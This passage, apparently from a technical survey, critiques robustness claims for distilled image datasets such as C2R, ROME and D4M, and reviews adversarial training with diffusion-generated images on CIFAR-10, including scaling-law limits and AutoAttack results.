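The published pseudocode attacks, scores and sorts a batch of photographs, but then seems to compute both losses on synthetic images and their attacked copies. If so, the photographs only determine the order in which the classes are used. Information about what a class such as trucks looks like would have to come from the synthetic images' starting state or the network's starting weights. The actual code probably uses the photographs more than this.

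### The ablation

Li and colleagues tested the two components separately with 10 images per class. The table gives average robust accuracy at 2/255, in percent.

| Curriculum | Contrastive loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 24.81 | 9.40 | 1.43 | 23.76 |
| Yes | No | 26.73 | 11.45 | 2.73 | 25.27 |
| No | Yes | 26.04 | 10.98 | 2.10 | 24.65 |
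| Yes | Yes | 28.41 | 12.30 | 3.74 | 26.62 |

Each component helps by one or two points, and the gains roughly add up. Oddly, the curriculum helps more than the contrastive loss on all four datasets, even though it changes only the order of the batches.

The ablation's averages leave out AutoAttack, the strongest test in the paper, so they don't show whether either component improves accuracy under it. The baseline in the top row is apparently ROME itself, because on the first three datasets its average is within 0.01 of ROME's mean accuracy under FGSM, PGD, CW, VMI-FGSM and Jitter.

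Replacing the line-search attack with ordinary multi-step PGD raised average accuracy by about 0.2 points on each dataset, but the line search made distillation 1.4 times as fast.

### Reading the main tables

Li and colleagues claim an average gain of 2.8 points over earlier robust distillation methods. The figure comes from tests at 2/255 without AutoAttack; the AutoAttack results appear only in an appendix. ROME is the only competitor in those tests designed for adversarial robustness. The others are MTT, SRe2L and the diffusion-based D4M.

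Two things limit how far the tables can be trusted. The D4M accuracies under AutoAttack match those in the benchmark by Wu, Du and colleagues to the second decimal (for example, 43.00% at 1/255 and 21.77% at 2/255 with 50 images per class). Li and colleagues evidently copied these rows, so the comparison assumes that both teams ran their attacks with the same settings. The C2R paper also doesn't give the number of PGD steps used in testing.

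The columns for 5 and 30 images per class are a more serious problem. At 2/255, ROME's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 47.94% with 10 images per class and 60.21% with 50. The table gives 54.08% for 30 images, which matches the midpoint of 54.075%. All 36 of ROME's figures for 5 and 30 images, over three datasets, five attacks and clean images, lie on a straight line between the neighbouring sizes to within rounding. So do all of C2R's clean and PGD accuracies. Independent measurements would not line up like that. The paper says that the team distilled data for 1, 10 and 50 images per class, so the other two columns appear to be interpolated, although the caption describes every result as an average of five runs. The AutoAttack accuracies for these two sizes don't follow the same lines, and their source is unclear.

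The next table therefore includes only the three sizes the team says it distilled. It gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small three-block convolutional network.

| Images per class | Data | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D4M | 23.39 | 8.86 | 7.88 | 2.44 | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 | ROME | 33.25 | 20.21 | 19.37 | 12.86 | 12.24 | 3.97 |
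| 1 | C2R | 35.04 | 23.84 | 21.20 | 14.26 | 13.36 | 4.17 |
| 10 | D4M | 48.16 | 20.14 | 18.51 | 5.86 | 5.07 | 0.33 |
| 10 | ROME | 47.94 | 24.01 | 16.10 | 3.57 | 2.03 | 0.82 |
| 10 | C2R | 48.31 | 29.12 | 18.95 | 6.84 | 2.31 | 0.88 |
| 50 | D4M | 69.81 | 23.08 | 21.77 | 3.84 | 3.50 | 0.06 |
| 50 | ROME | 60.21 | 20.90 | 18.99 | 3.74 | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| 50 | C2R | 64.73 | 27.04 | 22.49 | 4.93 | 3.56 | 2.58 |

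With 10 images per class, C2R and D4M have nearly the same clean accuracy, so this setting gives the most direct comparison of their robustness. At 2/255, C2R leads by nine points under PGD but by only 0.44 points under AutoAttack. That is 44 of the 10,000 test images, and the paper gives no standard deviations. D4M is ahead at the other three budgets in the AutoAttack table: 32.19% to 30.56% at 1/255, 10.23% to 6.38% at 3/255 and 5.07% to 2.31% at 4/255. The paper prints "+0.00" beside C2R's figure at these budgets, which could easily be mistaken for a tie.

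With 50 images per class, C2R is 0.7 points ahead at 2/255 and level at 4/255, but its clean accuracy is five points lower. ROME, which also optimises for robustness, has lower AutoAttack accuracy than D4M at both budgets for the two larger sizes.

With one image per class, C2R has a large lead over D4M, 21.20% to 7.88% at 2/255, and the AutoAttack results mostly agree with the PGD results. But D4M is a weak baseline at this size, since its network classifies fewer than a quarter of clean images correctly. In the benchmark by Wu, Du and colleagues, plain gradient matching (DC) comes within about three points of C2R at 2/255, and plain distribution matching within about two at 4/255. An IDM dataset with five images per class in the same benchmark kept 25.85% at 2/255, more than any C2R dataset on CIFAR-10. C2R's paper doesn't compare it with DC, distribution matching or IDM.

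At 8/255, C2R's best accuracy under PGD is 4.17%, and its best with 10 images per class is 0.88%. Both are far below the 26.18% that Tsilivis and colleagues' adversarially trained simple CNN kept under AutoAttack.

C2R's advantage over D4M is more consistent on CIFAR-100. With 10 images per class, C2R has 7.03% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with 6.69% for ROME and 3.70% for D4M, though its clean accuracy is three points below D4M's. On TinyImageNet with 50 images per class, D4M is more accurate than C2R, with 2.13% against 1.09% at 2/255 and 10.49% against 4.53% at 1/255. For the ImageNet subsets, Li and colleagues compare C2R only with MTT and report no AutoAttack results. On ImageNette with 10 images per class, C2R's accuracy is 2.5 points higher than MTT's under PGD but 2.6 points lower on clean images.

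### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

With 10 images per class at 2/255, C2R loses 35% of its PGD accuracy under AutoAttack, ROME loses 33%, and D4M loses only 8%. In the same comparison at 8/255, the adversarially trained simple CNN lost 17%, and the adv-KIP version lost everything. C2R's loss is therefore between that of ordinary adversarial training and that of adv-KIP, where PGD failed completely as a test of robustness.

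Obfuscated gradients are one possible cause, and a few other results support this explanation. On C2R data with 1 or 10 images per class, the one-step FGSM attack at 2/255 lowers accuracy slightly more than the iterative PGD attack does (to 28.24%, compared with 29.12% for PGD, with 10 images). This is the first warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. At 8/255 with 50 images per class, accuracy is 2.58% under PGD, 0.91% under FGSM and 0.17% under CW.

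Other results don't fit the explanation that the network is so confident that cross-entropy loses its gradient, as probably happened with adv-KIP. If that were the cause, an attack on the raw class scores, such as CW, should close most of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. But at 2/255, CW does no better than PGD. It leaves ROME with 25.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.01% under PGD and 16.10% under AutoAttack. For C2R on CIFAR-100, the figures are 12.72%, 11.38% and 7.03%. At 4/255, VMI-FGSM, which adds momentum and adjusts each gradient using gradients from nearby points, cuts C2R's accuracy with 10 images per class to 3.55%. That is about half of what PGD leaves and not far above AutoAttack's 2.31%. VMI-FGSM's success means that the gradients contain useful directions, which plain PGD may miss because the loss surface is bumpy.

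The gap could also come from weak PGD settings. PGD with too few or too short steps may not reach the edge of the perturbation budget, which would explain why FGSM sometimes beats it. AutoAttack runs for longer and targets nine wrong classes in turn. C2R also makes its data with a method related to PGD, so it is most likely to resist PGD. The gap varies in a way that no simple explanation would predict, falling to 11% of C2R's PGD accuracy with one image per class and 17% with 50.

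Separate results for AutoAttack's four components would narrow down the cause, as they did for adv-KIP. Gradient masking would be much more likely if Square alone reduced C2R's accuracy to 19% than if targeted APGD alone did.

It is also unclear which attack suite Li and colleagues ran. For AutoAttack they cite a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues on "adaptive auto attack", which is a different method from Croce and Hein's suite. But they describe several complementary attacks with no parameters to tune, which fits Croce and Hein's suite, and they say they follow the protocol of Wu, Du and colleagues, who used it. They therefore more likely ran the standard suite, but the paper doesn't name the component attacks. If the two teams used different suites, the close comparisons between C2R and D4M would mean little.

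C2R's results could also depend heavily on how the network is trained. Li and colleagues separately compared C2R with RDD, a distillation method designed for shifts in the data such as noise and blur, using RDD's settings. With 10 images per class, the network trained on C2R data reached 60.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, twelve points more than in the main table. On noisy images it scored 52.6%, against 49.5% for the RDD network. They ran no adversarial attacks under these settings. They also report no transfer to other kinds of network, and name this as a limitation. As of October 2026, nobody outside the two teams appears to have published a test of ROME or C2R, and no attack designed for either method seems to exist.

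## Generated images used with adversarial training

ROME, C2R and the other robust datasets are meant to let users train a model without running attacks. Another line of work keeps adversarial training and uses synthetic images only to enlarge the training set. It has produced the best results on CIFAR-10, about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255. In the tests above, standard training on a robust dataset reached at most 3.58% under the same attack and budget, with VGG11 on a variant of adv-KIP data.

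### How the images enter training

The basic procedure comes from Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*.

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs.
2. Draw new images from the generative model, and label each with the class that the classifier predicts.
3. Train a new network adversarially on a mixture of photographs and generated images.

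Write $D$ for the photographs, $\widehat D$ for the generated images and $f_{\mathrm{NR}}$ for the non-robust classifier. The last step solves

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\widehat D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,x+\delta,f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of photographs in each batch. Both terms contain the inner maximisation, so the attack also runs on every generated image.

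In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a generative model that takes the desired class as an input, so each image comes with its label. To build a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. They did not filter larger sets.

A classifier that is not robust can label the generated images used to train a robust one, because the robustness comes from the adversarial training. The classifier only has to label the unperturbed images correctly, and random sampling rarely produces an adversarial example. Even when the labelling classifier was only 74.47% accurate, adding generated images raised a medium-sized network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 58.15%.

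### Why more images help

Adversarial training on 50,000 photographs overfits badly. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 36 million parameters, for 400 epochs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.37% around epoch 91 and then fell to 45.29%, while its robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

They report a final gap of nearly 60 points between robust training and test accuracy. Their table gives 46.47% test accuracy under PGD, which allows a gap of at most 54 points, so the reported gap is slightly too high unless they measured the two figures differently. The gap is very large either way.

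The next table shows what happened when they added generated images. Accuracies are in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

With half a million images the late decline disappears, and further images add little. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity. Training length must also matter for the largest sets, because they count 50,000 images as one epoch whatever the size of the dataset. Their 400 epochs therefore use 20 million images in total, so the network can't see most of a set of 50 million. Training the same network for longer on a set of 20 million images raised accuracy to 67.31%.

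The generative model learns only from the same 50,000 photographs, so it isn't obvious that its images should add anything. Gowal and colleagues checked whether each image's nearest neighbour was a training photograph, a test photograph or another image produced by the same method. An ideal generator's images would split evenly between the three. Images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, split 29%, 29% and 42%. Images from mixup, a common augmentation that blends two photographs, were nearest to a training photograph 90% of the time and to a test photograph only 4% of the time. Mixup therefore mostly produces variations on the training photographs, while DDPM fills in some of the space between them.

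The quality of the generated images matters a good deal. A million DDPM images raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy to 60.73%, while a million from BigGAN, an older kind of generator, raised it only to 55.99%. Extremely blurry images drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class still gave 55.37%, about a point above the baseline. When Gowal and colleagues trained only on BigGAN images, the network scored 43.34% on real test photographs but about 95% on new BigGAN images, so it was robust mainly on the generator's distribution.

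### Results from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues raised the best AutoAttack accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%. They used the same architecture as the previous best network, WRN-70-16, and 100 million DDPM images. The robustness does not appear to come from masked gradients. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 68.46%, its targeted attack reduced it further to 66.13%, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no more adversarial examples. With adv-KIP data, by contrast, Square Attack found adversarial examples for most of the images that had survived the cross-entropy attack.

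In 2023 Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, changed little else and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then studied how to divide compute between network and data. They concluded that the 2023 network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same compute, a network less than a third the size reached 71.59%, and their largest run reached 73.71%. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on generated images.

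Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report a higher figure, 74.97%. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, on the 50 million images from 2023. They present this as a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, but their comparison omits the 73.71% from 2024, and the gain over that result is only 1.3 points.

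| | Network | Distinct generated images | Images seen in training | Compute | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16, 267M parameters | 100M | 100M | about 30 hours on 32 TPUv3 cores | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16, 267M | 50M | 100M | eight A100 graphics cards, about $2\times10^{20}$ operations | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16, 366M | 300M | 500M | over $10^{21}$ operations | 93.68 | 73.71 |
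| Wu, Song and colleagues | ViT-L/2, similar in size to WRN-70-16 | 50M | 500M | about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

Some of the compute figures are estimates. The 30 hours is five times the six hours reported for a run one fifth as long. The 43 hours is calculated from the reported training speed, assuming an epoch is again 50,000 images. The figure of $2\times10^{20}$ comes from applying a formula from Bartoldson and colleagues to the 2023 run. None of the figures includes the compute used to generate the images.

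The 74.97% figure still lacks independent confirmation. The best verified result is the 2024 network's 73.71%, which RobustBench ranked first in April 2026. The second entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), shows why verification matters. It takes the same trained network and inserts an operation before each activation function that flattens small variations around a channel's average value. The modified network scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but the flattened regions have no useful gradient. When the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation, the workaround of Athalye and colleagues, accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

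Researchers have also begun to use diffusion models for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supplements adversarial training with a training signal that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent gains on several datasets.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to training runs that differed in network size, number of images and image quality. For a network with $N$ parameters that sees $D$ images, the loss is approximately

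$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E,$$

where $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy, $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, as measured by a 40-step PGD attack that usually leaves about a point more than AutoAttack.

For their best image generator, $B$ is about 7.5 and $E$ is about 0.56. With 366 million parameters and 500 million images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a loss of 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74%. Doubling both the network and the data takes four times the compute and raises accuracy by only about 1.5 points. With unlimited compute, accuracy would level off near 84%, because $E$ doesn't shrink. If the generated images were indistinguishable from real ones, $E$ would be 0.48 and the limit about 90%. They estimate that getting close to that limit would take around $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions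 of times as many as their largest run used.

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changed what the image shows. Three members of the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, reviewed the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network misclassified. By their criteria, 727 no longer showed the labelled class, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. Assuming people correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Three researchers from one group are a small sample, but the result suggests that 100% is not a sensible target at 8/255.

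### How much the images contribute

None of these papers appears to report the most relevant control for robust datasets, which is standard training on the same generated images followed by evaluation with AutoAttack. It is therefore unknown how much robustness the images would give without adversarial training.

Standard training on generated images probably gives close to zero robust accuracy at 8/255. The generative models try to reproduce the distribution of the photographs, and standard training on the photographs themselves gives almost no robust accuracy. A better generator should also reproduce their fragile patterns more faithfully. The closest evidence comes from D4M, a distillation method that generates its images with a diffusion model. Standard training on 500 of its CIFAR-10 images gave 0.06% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. This is limited evidence about training on 50 million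 images, because the set was so much smaller and the network was small.

Network size also complicates any comparison with the distilled datasets. The 73.71% comes from a network with 366 million parameters, whereas most tests on distilled data used a small network with three or four convolutional blocks. The difference in robust accuracy therefore combines the effects of network size, number of images and attacks during training.

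The ResNet-18 results partly separate these effects. Gowal and colleagues trained one adversarially on photographs alone and measured 50.64% at 8/255. With 100 million generated images and longer training, it reached 58.50%. The ResNet-18 that Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on their three-level data, without attacks, kept 26.79% at half that budget. Adversarial training therefore needs neither a large network nor generated images to far outperform that dataset, since the generated images and longer training added only about eight points. The two teams' training procedures differed in other ways, so the size of the lead is only a rough guide.

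The comparison can't show whether a much larger robust dataset would work without attacks during training. The robust CIFAR-10 datasets in the earlier sections contain at most 50,000 images, and nobody seems to have optimised millions of images for robustness under standard training.

Generated datasets can also be shared. Gowal and colleagues published theirs, and Wu, Song and colleagues reused the images from 2023. But everyone who trains on them still has to run the attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step takes nine times the compute of an ordinary one. The earlier estimate was eleven times, and theirs is lower because the attack needs gradients only for the image, not for the weights. The missing control would therefore take about a ninth of the compute of the adversarial run it accompanies.
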